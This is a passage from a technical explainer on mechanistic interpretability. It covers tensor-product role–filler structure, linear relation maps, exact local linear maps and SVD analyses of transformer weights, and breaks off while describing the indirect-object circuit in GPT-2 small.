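A sum of outer products can also represent a piece of data, such as a sentence. If we represent "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" gets exactly the same representation. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Each word is a filler and each position in the structure is a role. We take the outer product of each filler with its role and add up the results:

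T = f_cats r_subjectᵀ + f_chase r_verbᵀ + f_dogs r_objectᵀ

This has the same form as the associative memory, with roles as keys and fillers as values. If the role vectors are perpendicular and of length one, T r_subject = f_cats. If they are only linearly independent, "unbinding" vectors can still retrieve each filler exactly, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes. These vectors are the corrected read directions from the example above. So a sentence, which we normally think of as an operand, can act as an operation that takes a role and returns a word.

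Smolensky offered this as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training. Their method, DISCOVER, was first applied to small recurrent networks in 2019, and the 2026 paper extends it to large language models. A researcher first proposes which roles and fillers an input contains. DISCOVER then learns a vector for each role and filler, along with a matrix M and a constant b, so that M vec(T) + b is as close as possible to the network's activation vector. M is needed because a model's activations are vectors of a fixed size. The researcher then replaces the real activation with the approximation and checks whether the network still gives the right output.

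On networks trained to reverse lists of letters, this worked almost perfectly when the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, and failed when every letter had the same role. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21, so having more parameters to fit doesn't by itself explain the success.

The hardest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy came within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six. They also edited the structure. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the outer-product term for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the term for "polite"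 as a modifier of the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". About 90% of edits succeeded across the 31 kinds tested.

A good fit alone would not show that a model combines roles and fillers systematically. If the role and filler vectors have enough dimensions, every pair can have its own independent entry in T, and M can then assign that pair any vector. The outer product would only index a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the fitting. For instance, the training data for DISCOVER might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. With a lookup table, the vectors for the missing pairs could only be guessed. DISCOVER clearly beat that baseline for nearly all the networks, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. This is good evidence that the models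 do combine roles and fillers systematically.

The DISCOVER result is weaker evidence for outer products in particular. Several other ways of binding two vectors together are special cases of the form that DISCOVER fits, so the method can't distinguish between them. The inputs came from narrow templates, and people had to guess the roles. Because DISCOVER fits activations, it doesn't show how the model's weights produce these vectors. McCoy and colleagues don't assume that the networks compute outer products internally.

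### Words as operations

Linguists have proposed more directly that some words are operands and others are operations. In *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, Baroni and Zamparelli (2010) gave each noun a vector based on its use in a corpus, and learned a matrix for each adjective from examples. The vector for "red car" is then the matrix for "red" times the vector for "car". They reported that this method predicted the vectors of adjective–noun phrases outside the training data significantly better than rival methods did.

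The main alternative was to multiply each word's vector by a fixed matrix and add the results. Fang (2013), in slides also titled *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, lists "red car", "big mouse", "alleged thief" and "fake Picasso" as phrases that suggest why addition might not be enough. A red car is red and is a car, but a fake Picasso is not a Picasso, so the effect of "fake" has to depend on the noun.

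A smaller example shows the limits of addition. Suppose the instruction is either "repeat" or "give the opposite", and the word is either "hot" or "cold". Let the model answer "hot" if a score is positive and "cold" if it is negative, and let the score be a sum of one number for the instruction and one for the word. Then

repeat + hot > 0 and opposite + cold > 0

repeat + cold < 0 and opposite + hot < 0

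Adding the two inequalities in the top line shows that the sum of all four numbers is positive, while adding the two in the bottom line shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of numbers works. With matrices, "repeat" can be the identity and "opposite" can be the matrix that swaps the two words.

Storing an adjective as a matrix takes n² numbers, compared with n for a noun stored as a vector. A transformer has no separate type for adjectives. Every token enters the residual stream as a vector of the same size, and the same weight matrices apply to all words. If a language model does treat part of a text as an operation, it has to construct that operation as it runs.

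### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for operations of this kind in factual recall. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a good model predicts "trumpet". They took the vector s for the subject from a middle layer, at its last token, and the final-layer vector o from which the model predicts the next token. The computation between the two involves many nonlinear layers. They tested whether one linear map plus a constant could stand in for all of it, with the same map serving every musician:

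o ≈ βW s + b

They computed W from eight example subjects instead of training it. For each subject, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of o changes with each entry of s, and then they averaged the eight matrices. The constant b comes from the same examples. They needed the factor β because the averaged Jacobian underestimated how much o changes between subjects. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without β, b dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

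Hernandez and colleagues tried this on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the map's top token matched the model's own for a majority of subjects. Adding a constant vector to s did worse, and so did a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly.

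They also used the maps to change the model's answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they subtracted the output vector for Davis from the one for a guitarist and multiplied the difference by an approximate inverse of W. This inverse kept only the largest singular values of W, because the small ones become large when inverted and would have dominated the result. Adding the product to Davis's vector should change the answer. For the relations they show in detail, this worked about as well as replacing Davis's vector with the guitarist's. For almost all relations, edits succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers. One likely reason is that an edit depends only on the difference between two outputs, so errors in b cancel.

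Here W summarises what many layers do to similar inputs. It is not one of the model's weight matrices, so we can infer little about any particular weight from a finding about W.

Given a matrix for each relation, we can treat the matrices as vectors and look for what they share. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) does this with the same 47 relations. Stored separately, the matrices take about 788 million numbers. The paper instead gives each relation a vector r and trains a single shared structure that maps r linearly to the relation's matrix W. With fewer than a million numbers, this structure predicted the correct answers better than the separate Jacobian-based maps did.

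Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation to find out why so few numbers were enough. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were nearly interchangeable. The occupation map even worked better on characteristics than the map made for characteristics. The researchers concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and don't encode specific relations.

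The shared structure generalised poorly. On a larger set of 79 relations, it was right for 42% of subjects held out from training, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. It could produce a working map for a new relation only if the training set contained a closely related one. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on some operations, such as "plus 6" or "times 9", it produced maps for others that were right 96% of the time. This may well be because arithmetic operations vary in a regular way that most relations between people, places and companies don't.

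Rohweder and colleagues also predicted which relations a linear map would fit, without using the relation itself. The fit varied widely. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, maps for the capital cities of countries matched the model 87.5% of the time, and maps for people's fathers 7.5%. To make the prediction, they computed an averaged Jacobian for each type of subject from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", then measured how highly this general-purpose map ranked the answer the model would give when asked about a specific relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation's own linear map worked. So a linear map seems to succeed mainly when the operand, the subject's vector, already makes the answer prominent, which leaves less for the operation to do than it first appears.

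The same paper gives reasons to distrust some of the high scores. These studies check only the first token of an answer. When Rohweder and colleagues had the model name the universities that 91 people attended, 54 of its answers began with "University". A map that ignored the person and always produced "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time. A relation with only two possible answers, such as the gender of a name, is also easy to match for reasons that have little to do with linearity.

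### An exact linear map for a single input

The relation maps are approximations that cover many inputs. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, instead finds a linear map that is exact but covers only one. For a given text with token embeddings x₀, …, x_k, the model's final vector is

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

with one matrix for each token. In Qwen 3 14B, this sum matched the model's actual output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered models with up to 70 billion parameters at lower precision.

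The method extends freezing from the attention weights to all the nonlinear steps. We can write each step as its input multiplied by a factor that depends on that input. For example, the Swish activation function multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, a number between 0 and 1. Golden runs the model once, fixes all these factors at the values they took, and computes the Jacobian of the resulting function.

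Swish shows why the map has to change with the input. At z = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so the frozen map is "multiply by 0.731", which gives the correct output of 0.731. At z = 2 the same map gives 1.46, but the correct output is 1.76, because the sigmoid has risen to 0.881. The slope of Swish at z = 1 is 0.928, since it includes the change in the sigmoid. That slope predicts the effect of a small change in z, but multiplying z by it doesn't reproduce the output. In a full model, thousands of factors like this change whenever the text does, so the matrices have to be recomputed for every input. Golden reports that they become very different even a short distance from the original input.

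A matrix that reproduces a model's output exactly at one input is weak evidence of how the model computed that output. For any non-zero x and any y, the outer product y xᵀ/(x·x) sends x exactly to y, whatever process produced y. If Golden's matrices are informative, it is because they follow the model's own path from input to output. That path still doesn't determine them completely. The MLP layers of many current models multiply two vectors that both depend on the input, Swish(Ax) and Bx, entry by entry. Golden freezes Swish(Ax) in Llama models and leaves Bx free. One could instead freeze Bx and the sigmoid inside Swish, and leave Ax free. Both choices reproduce the output exactly but give different matrices. This is the same ambiguity about operation and operand as in the vectorisation identity, but here it changes the resulting matrix.

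The matrices have some readable structure. Golden measured their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A single outer product has a stable rank of 1. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so it was almost a single outer product. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading write directions corresponded to plausible next words, including "most" and "first". Some of the read directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", while others had no clear connection to the text.

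Golden also used a matrix from one text as an operation on another. He took the matrix that a middle layer had applied to "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's activations. The model continued the phrase with the Golden Gate Bridge. He gives only three such examples, one per model, and calls them pilot results.

### Where the reading fails

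A linear map can't produce an output only when two inputs occur together. Because W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, a matrix that writes u when a and b are both present must also write part of u for at least one of them alone. An MLP layer can avoid this with a bias and a ReLU. If a and b each contribute 1 to a neuron's input and the bias subtracts 1, the neuron outputs zero unless both are present. But this operation isn't linear, and describing the layer's two weight matrices separately omits the bias and ReLU that enforce the condition.

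Attention scores don't fit this reading either. The score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j is a number computed from two token vectors, one on each side of the matrix. We could call W_QK the operation and the pair of vectors its operand, or we could equally say that the current token supplies an operation, x_iᵀ W_QK, which the head applies to every earlier token. The second description is often more natural, because the current token determines what in an earlier token raises the score. Under this description, the read direction W_QKᵀ x_i is different for each token, so no fixed list of read directions taken from the weights will contain it. It is still always a linear combination of the directions that W_QK can read.

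What the head does with the scores raises the same problem. Put the residual-stream vectors for all positions side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and let A be the matrix of attention weights. The head's output is W_OV X Aᵀ, or in vector form

vec(W_OV X Aᵀ) = (A ⊗ W_OV) vec(X)

W_OV acts on the content of each vector, and A moves that content between positions. W_OV is fixed after training, but the head computes A from X, so one of the operation's two parts depends on the operand.

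## Do the singular vectors of trained weights have readable meanings?

The SVD splits any weight matrix into pairs of read and write directions, whether or not training gave those directions a meaning. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture took the SVD of weight matrices in GPT-2 and turned each direction into a list of tokens. Many of the lists had an obvious theme.

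### From a singular vector to a list of words

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, the SVD of a head's OV matrix has 64 terms σ u vᵀ. Millidge and Black labeled a term by projecting its write direction u onto the vocabulary and reading the highest-scoring tokens. In the MLP matrices, the same method works only for the read directions of W_in and the write directions of W_out, which lie in the residual stream. The directions on the other side of each matrix are over neurons, so they can't be projected directly onto the vocabulary.

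Dar and colleagues had already projected weights onto the vocabulary without an SVD. They treated a head's OV matrix as a sum of "subheads", each the outer product of a column of W_O and a row of W_V, and found that the two vectors in a subhead tend to be related in vocabulary space. This finding may describe the head rather than any particular subhead. A change of basis inside the head replaces all of its subheads without changing what the head does, and the relation can survive that change. For example, if a head simply copies, so that W_O is close to the transpose of W_V, each column of W_O is close to the matching row of W_V in every rotated basis.

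Millidge and Black found the singular vectors much easier to read than individual neurons, most of which looked polysemantic under the projection. In one head of layer 22, separate directions covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in the same layer had directions for frost, rain, killing and dogs, with no common subject. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they read both ends of each direction. Sometimes the two ends were opposites, such as fire and ice. An outer product has no threshold, so a term that writes "fire" when its reading is positive writes "ice" when the reading is negative.

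The first direction, which has the largest singular value, was usually an exception. It tended to have the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. Davis Brown reports something similar for VGG-16, an image classifier, where the first direction often responded to a fur or hair texture shared by many classes.

### Counting the readable directions

Millidge and Black estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later blocks were highly interpretable. For a more careful count, they checked the top 40 read directions of every W_in in GPT-2 medium by hand, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions that clearly mixed several themes. The interpretable share rose almost steadily with depth.

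Labelling every head in a larger model by hand would have taken hundreds of hours, so they also tried GPT-3. They used one prompt to ask what the words in a list had in common and a second to ask whether the proposed answer was right. They counted a direction as readable only if the second response confirmed the first. They ran this on the top 30 directions of the MLP matrices in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. The share of readable directions rose from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones.

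The hand count and the GPT-3 count disagreed about the weaker singular vectors. In the hand count, the share of readable vectors was highest in the middle ranks and fell for the weaker ones. In the GPT-3 count, the share was about the same, 70–80%, at every rank examined. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency and warned that GPT-3 tended to produce themes even for meaningless lists, which the second prompt only partly corrected.

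In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) repeated the exercise on the OV matrices of the smallest GPT-2 and examined the read directions as well as the write directions. Molina found no interpretable heads among the 12 in the first layer, one in the sixth, and nine in the last. One of those nine dealt with jobs and industries. It read "Dairy" and wrote "USDA" (the US agriculture department), and it read "trading" and wrote "Sales". Molina also judged interpretability by eye, but the results support both the basic finding and the increase with depth.

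### What the word lists leave open

Millidge and Black applied the method to matrices of random numbers and found no themes. So the themes must come from the trained weights, not from the vocabulary projection alone.

This control doesn't show that the singular vectors are more readable than other directions in the same matrix. A head can write to only 64 dimensions, and if it specialises in one subject, any direction within those dimensions might give a readable list. One could test this by randomly rotating the 64 write directions among themselves and having someone label the old and new lists without knowing which was which. Millidge and Black didn't report such a test. They also didn't report how often GPT-3 found a theme in lists from random matrices, which would have given a false-positive rate.

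The top tokens also leave out much of a singular vector. Millidge and Black tried to search the model for a concept by turning words into a query vector and finding the singular vectors most similar to it. Even when they built the query from a singular vector's own top tokens, its cosine similarity with that singular vector (the dot product after scaling both to length one) was only about 0.5. The query accounted for about a quarter of the singular vector's squared length.

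A label should also predict what the direction does to the model's output. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They added a write direction u to the residual stream and measured the rank correlation between the resulting change in the logits and the vocabulary projection's scores for u. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked all tokens identically. For MLP output matrices, it was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.14 and 0.35 around the middle layers, and 0.91 in the last layer.

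These directions came from a variant of the SVD, but the result should still make us cautious about labels from early layers in general, because directions there act mostly through later modules. It also suggests another explanation for the increase with depth in GPT-2. Early directions may be as meaningful as late ones, but in ways that a list of tokens can't show.

### Three objections to the SVD

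Readers of Millidge and Black's work pointed out that close singular values make individual singular directions unstable, and that the plotted values for an OV matrix looked nearly equal. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because its scale had to include the values beyond the 64th, which are zero apart from rounding error, and this made the first 64 look flat. In a new plot, the first 64 values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was especially close to its neighbours.

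If the largest singular value is around 10, as the original plot suggested, an exponential fall to 0.6 over 64 values makes each about 4% smaller than the one before. Near a singular value of 1, the gap is then about 0.04. A change to the matrix of that size, less than half a percent of its largest singular value, could turn neighbouring vectors by large angles. The reply resolves the worst version of the problem, but the weaker directions still look fragile. Comparing the directions at two late checkpoints of the same training run would be a simple test.

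Another objection is that readable clusters are easy to get. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique in information retrieval, counts how often each word occurs in each document and takes the SVD of the resulting table. Its directions also tend to group related words, although nothing in the table processes language. One could reply that much of what a language model does with meaning may rest on the same statistical associations. That seems plausible to me, but a readable list would still be weak evidence of a distinct computation, and the evidence has to come from removing the direction and seeing what changes.

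Superposition is the most basic problem, because the SVD of an OV matrix returns at most 64 directions and so can't list hundreds of superposed features. Millidge and Black accepted this, but replied that nobody knows how much of the extra capacity from superposition models use. They added that if a model stores related features close together, a singular vector may capture something like their average.

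*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with SVD directions in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 189 of the 82,525 features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of the top 50 SVD directions in their layer. This doesn't show that the SVD misses almost everything, because the 18 layers have only 900 such directions in total, and even a perfect one-to-one match would have covered about 1% of the features. The paper also took the SVD of the model's activations, not its weights.

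A better reply is that a single head may not need many features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model that stored 100 features in 50 dimensions, with an attention head that had to respond to 20 particular pairs of them. After training, the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix lined up with the 40 features in those pairs. Training had also made these features nearly perpendicular to the others, which reduces interference. So the SVD can find the features that one head uses even when the model as a whole is in superposition, as long as the head uses fewer features than it has dimensions.

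They also proved that training a head to respond to just one pair of features, x in the current token and y in an earlier one, gives a QK matrix of rank one. Its singular vectors point exactly along x and y if the model's features are spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise they tilt away from x and y, which keeps the head from responding to other features, much like the corrected read directions in the associative memory. When the researchers made the toy model's features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the singular vectors and the features stayed above 0.75.

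### Why QK matrices resist labels

Millidge and Black never got readable lists from QK matrices. They suspected that these matrices often match tokens by position or grammar rather than meaning. For example, an induction head's QK matrix matches information about the previous token, whatever that token is, so a list of words describes it poorly.

Molina found some exceptions. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, where the residual stream still consists mostly of token embeddings, one singular direction linked "self", "class" and "import" to "Python". Applying whole QK matrices from that layer to common nouns also gave clear patterns. Three heads matched a noun with another copy of itself, and a fourth matched it with words that could come before it, such as "space" and "lunch" before "time". The deeper layers examined gave no clear patterns for these nouns, although some query-side singular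 vectors in the last layer had recognisable themes.

A direction can matter without having a readable list, though. Franco and colleagues split attention scores in Pythia-160M into one term for each singular direction:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_j)

They looked at heads already known to help the model work out who receives something in a sentence. Between one and four terms were typically enough to account for a head's preference for the token it attended to. That count makes the preference look more concentrated than it is, because some terms are negative and a few large positive ones can reach the total by themselves. The stronger evidence is that the concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The vocabulary studies lack this kind of control. The result shows that the SVD's directions are special for these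 heads, but not what those directions mean.

### Removing a direction

Millidge and Black subtracted single terms from the OV matrix of the head with the fire and ice directions, then tested the model on a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" far more than deleting the head's other directions did. Deleting the ice direction raised it, so both effects were what the directions' labels would lead us to expect.

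The effect was rarely large enough to change what the model did overall. Millidge and Black attributed this to redundancy, since many heads and MLP layers seem to do similar work, and said that useful edits would need to change several matrices together. Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but the effects would also be small if the directions were only a minor part of how the model produces these words. One could distinguish these explanations by removing every direction labelled "fire" throughout the model and checking whether it could still complete sentences about fire. Another suggestion was to delete all the readable directions, or all the unreadable ones, and compare the damage. Millidge and Black hadn't tried this, and suspected that it would scramble the network.

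CLIP's image encoder provides a better test because CLIP places pictures and captions in a shared space, so researchers can label a direction in the encoder with whole phrases instead of tokens. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) took the SVD of the OV matrices in the last four layers of such an encoder, which gives 4,096 terms. They described each write direction as a sum of a few phrases from a large list of concepts. Their algorithm adds one phrase at a time and scores a phrase higher if it fits the part of the vector still unexplained and resembles those already chosen. It described one direction with "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another with "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

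A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated these descriptions as coherent, as expected, since the algorithm rewards coherence directly. The more important result is that replacing the singular vectors in the last layer with vectors rebuilt from the phrases barely changed the analyzed model's accuracy at classifying images. Even 50 phrases didn't rebuild every vector perfectly, so the missing parts apparently mattered little for these tasks.

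Gentile and colleagues then used the labels to fix a known fault, the model's reliance on backgrounds when classifying birds. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, which such a model gets wrong. GPT-5-mini picked out the singular vectors whose labels concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set the corresponding singular values to zero. The "worst group" below is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate.

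| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random terms removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background terms removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random removal shows that the labels carry information about what the terms do. But removing whole heads, which an earlier method had labelled using images, achieves most of the gain. Removing individual terms instead adds 0.9 percentage points overall and 2.6 in the worst group. Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets. When Gentile and colleagues suppressed directions related to nudity and violence, the rate at which the model returned safe results for unsafe searches rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text and from 38.9% to 40.4% for images. A model trained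 for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

### Faster and finer decompositions

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply the SVD to the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models. They call each term a detector–effector unit, with the read direction as the detector and the write direction as the effector, and measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. They report that this identifies the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. The speed is an advantage, but it is little evidence that the units are the right ones. Another difficulty is that the terms of W_in write to the neurons, where the activation function acts on their sum, so the effect of one term depends on the others. The terms of W_out don't have this problem, because their outputs add up in the residual stream.

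Manvi and Tajreen ask whether one SVD of the whole matrix is the best choice. They cut each weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns, usually 512 wide, and take the SVD of each block separately, so each term reads from only one block of the input. Over 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, they measured the average share of a matrix's output along each write direction and subtracted the share along a random direction. They did this for the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream. In layer 12, the MLP output matrix scored 12.2% with blocks and 1.5% with the ordinary SVD. In layer 18, the attention output matrix scored 38.3% with blocks and 10.2% with the ordinary SVD.

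The measure favours blocks. The ordinary SVD's write directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%. With the default settings, this limits the average share to 2.8% for the MLP matrix, which has 36 directions, and 12.5% for the attention matrix, which has eight. Directions from different blocks can overlap and count the same output several times. They do here, since eight directions averaging 38.3% add up to 306%. A fair comparison would measure how much of the output each set of directions reproduces together.

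Manvi and Tajreen also report that all 182 matrices they tested passed their checks, but the thresholds were loose. One check, which didn't apply in the first six layers, required a correlation of only 0.05 between a direction's effect and its vocabulary scores, or a similarly small overlap in the top 20 tokens. Two kinds of matrix failed in their original form and passed only after the researchers replaced them with versions adjusted to real activations. The program also tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. The paper doesn't claim to have found human-readable concepts, and the pass rate is not evidence for any.

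### Does a large singular value mean an important direction?

Most of these studies start with the largest singular values, even though a term's effect also depends on the inputs the matrix receives. A term with σ = 0.1 and a typical reading of 50 outputs a vector of length 5, while one with σ = 2 and a typical reading of 1 outputs a vector of length 2. Later layers may also respond more to a small output than to a large one.

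Removing weak terms can even improve a model's answers. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) replaced selected weight matrices with low-rank approximations, some of which discarded about 99% of the matrix's terms, and found that three language models became better at answering questions on five datasets. The improvements came from particular matrices, especially in the MLP layers near the end of the network. Some of the discarded terms promoted very common words, and others promoted wrong answers of the right kind, such as a different city when the answer was a city. These terms had meanings even though each was weak, and together they could outweigh the stronger terms that favoured the right answer.

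Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, reached the opposite practical conclusion. They used random matrix theory, which predicts the range of singular values in a large matrix of independent random numbers. The range begins at zero for a square matrix, but in a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, the smallest value should be about a third of the largest. A trained matrix of this shape can therefore have singular values too small to be random, which suggests that training weakened those directions. They found values both too small and too large to be random in the MLP matrices of Pythia and BERT, an older Google model. In BERT, the read directions at both extremes often had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with one of the main directions of variation in the layer's real inputs, while those in the middle of the range had much lower similarity.

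They then removed the singular values of Pythia one tenth at a time, from every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always did the most damage. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt the model's predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle.

To explain the conflict with Sharma and colleagues, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, while removing it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy. They concluded that small singular values matter mainly once a model has been fine-tuned, and warned that pruning a model trained to behave safely could undo that training. The warning is sensible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish the explanation, because fine-tuning gives a model a chance to recover from an earlier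 removal but not from a later one. Their Pythia results also show that small values can matter without any fine-tuning.

Attention scores show a similar pattern. In the Pythia heads that Franco and colleagues studied, the terms that contributed most to which token a head attended to often had some of the smallest singular values in that head's QK matrix. An analyst who kept only the few terms with the largest singular values would have missed them.

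An algorithm may also need too many terms for a short list to describe it. Xu (2025, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*) trained 15 small transformers, with between 315,000 and 2.2 million parameters, on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The tasks were x + y, x · y and x² + y², and all the models learned them almost perfectly. Xu then took the difference between each matrix's final and initial weights and kept only the strongest terms of its SVD. Keeping 50 terms per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared size of the change, but accuracy was close to chance. With 64 terms, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, depending on the model.

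Xu did find a different kind of compact description. Xu treated all the weights of a model as one long vector and looked for the main directions in which it moved during training. Five of them were enough to rebuild a model with 93–99% accuracy. This is not very surprising, because training leads to the final weights, and a single direction from the initial weights to the final ones would rebuild the model exactly. Each direction also specifies a change to every matrix, so the directions don't divide the model into smaller parts.

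The SVD results are harder to dismiss, though they have limits. Xu cut all the matrices at once, so their errors could compound, and answers in arithmetic modulo 97 are either right or wrong, whereas language often tolerates small errors. The sizes of the singular values didn't reveal the separate algorithms, but directions chosen for their effect on a task separated them much better. Removing ten directions based on the gradients for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by at most one point.

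## Do low-rank directions show how attention heads work together?

Many of the directions that an attention head writes have little direct effect on the prediction but matter because later heads read them. Researchers have experimentally traced several circuits, which are groups of heads that carry out a task together. These circuits are a harder test for the SVD than word lists, because the SVD's directions should match connections already found by other means.

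### A head as one product of two parts

As we saw earlier, a head with fixed attention weights acts on a whole text as the matrix A ⊗ W_OV, in which A moves information between positions and W_OV changes its content. Take a text of two tokens, where the second token gives 30% of its attention to the first. If we stack the two token vectors into one long vector, the head multiplies it by

A ⊗ W_OV = [[W_OV, 0], [0.3 W_OV, 0.7 W_OV]]

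Each block of A ⊗ W_OV is W_OV scaled by an entry of A, whereas a general linear map could have a different matrix in each block. Every entry of A ⊗ W_OV is an entry of A times an entry of W_OV, so the head is a single outer product of vec(A) and vec(W_OV), apart from the order of the entries. A layer with 12 heads is a sum of 12 such outer products.

This form limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues give an example from one-layer models, where a head that attends to "keep" helps predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head's effect on the next token is the attention from "in" or "at" to "keep", multiplied by how much "keep" promotes "mind" or "bay". The effects on the four combinations form an outer product, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

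The two-part form is exact for a fixed attention pattern. If we replace the word at position j, changing its vector from x_j to x_j′, the form predicts that the head's output at position i changes by A_ij W_OV(x_j′ − x_j). In the real model, the new word also changes A_ij and, because the attention weights sum to one, the weights on other words. The form therefore describes what the head did on one text, and predicts its behaviour on another only if the attention pattern stays the same.

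### How one head reads what another wrote

What a head writes stays in the residual stream until a later module removes it, so heads several layers apart can be connected. Suppose the earlier head's OV matrix W₁ has the SVD Σ_a σ_a u_a v_aᵀ and the later head's OV matrix W₂ has the SVD Σ_b τ_b p_b q_bᵀ. If the later head attends to a position where the earlier one wrote, the information passes through both matrices:

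W₂W₁ = Σ_a Σ_b τ_b σ_a (q_b · u_a) p_b v_aᵀ

The dot product q_b · u_a compares a direction that the earlier head writes with one that the later head reads. If the two directions are perpendicular, no signal passes between them.

Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's values. If both attention patterns are fixed, the two heads together have the form A₂A₁ ⊗ W₂W₁, so they act like a single "virtual" head. An earlier head can also change where the later one attends, by writing to the token that supplies the query (Q-composition) or to a token that supplies a key (K-composition). An induction head relies on K-composition, since it finds "Sally" using the information about "Aunt" that an earlier head wrote to that token. In a QK matrix, both vectors of a singular term are read directions, one for the current token and one for the earlier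 token. We therefore replace W₂ with W_QK for K-composition and with the transpose of W_QK for Q-composition.

To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score:

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. If we substitute the two SVDs, the squared score becomes a weighted average of all the squared dot products (q_b · u_a)², with weights proportional to τ_b²σ_a².

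This average can hide a narrow connection. In GPT-2 small, two heads with unrelated directions would score about 1/√768, or 0.036. If one of the earlier head's 64 write directions exactly matched one of the later head's 64 read directions, and all the singular values were equal, the score would rise only to about 0.039, because the match is one pair out of 4,096. Scoring that write direction alone against the later head would give 0.125, more than three times the score of an unrelated direction.

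### Giving a drink to Mary

The best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, and the model has to avoid "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit in 2022 by experimenting on whole heads. Its main path has three steps:

1. A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first and records that the name has already occurred.
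2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the final "to".
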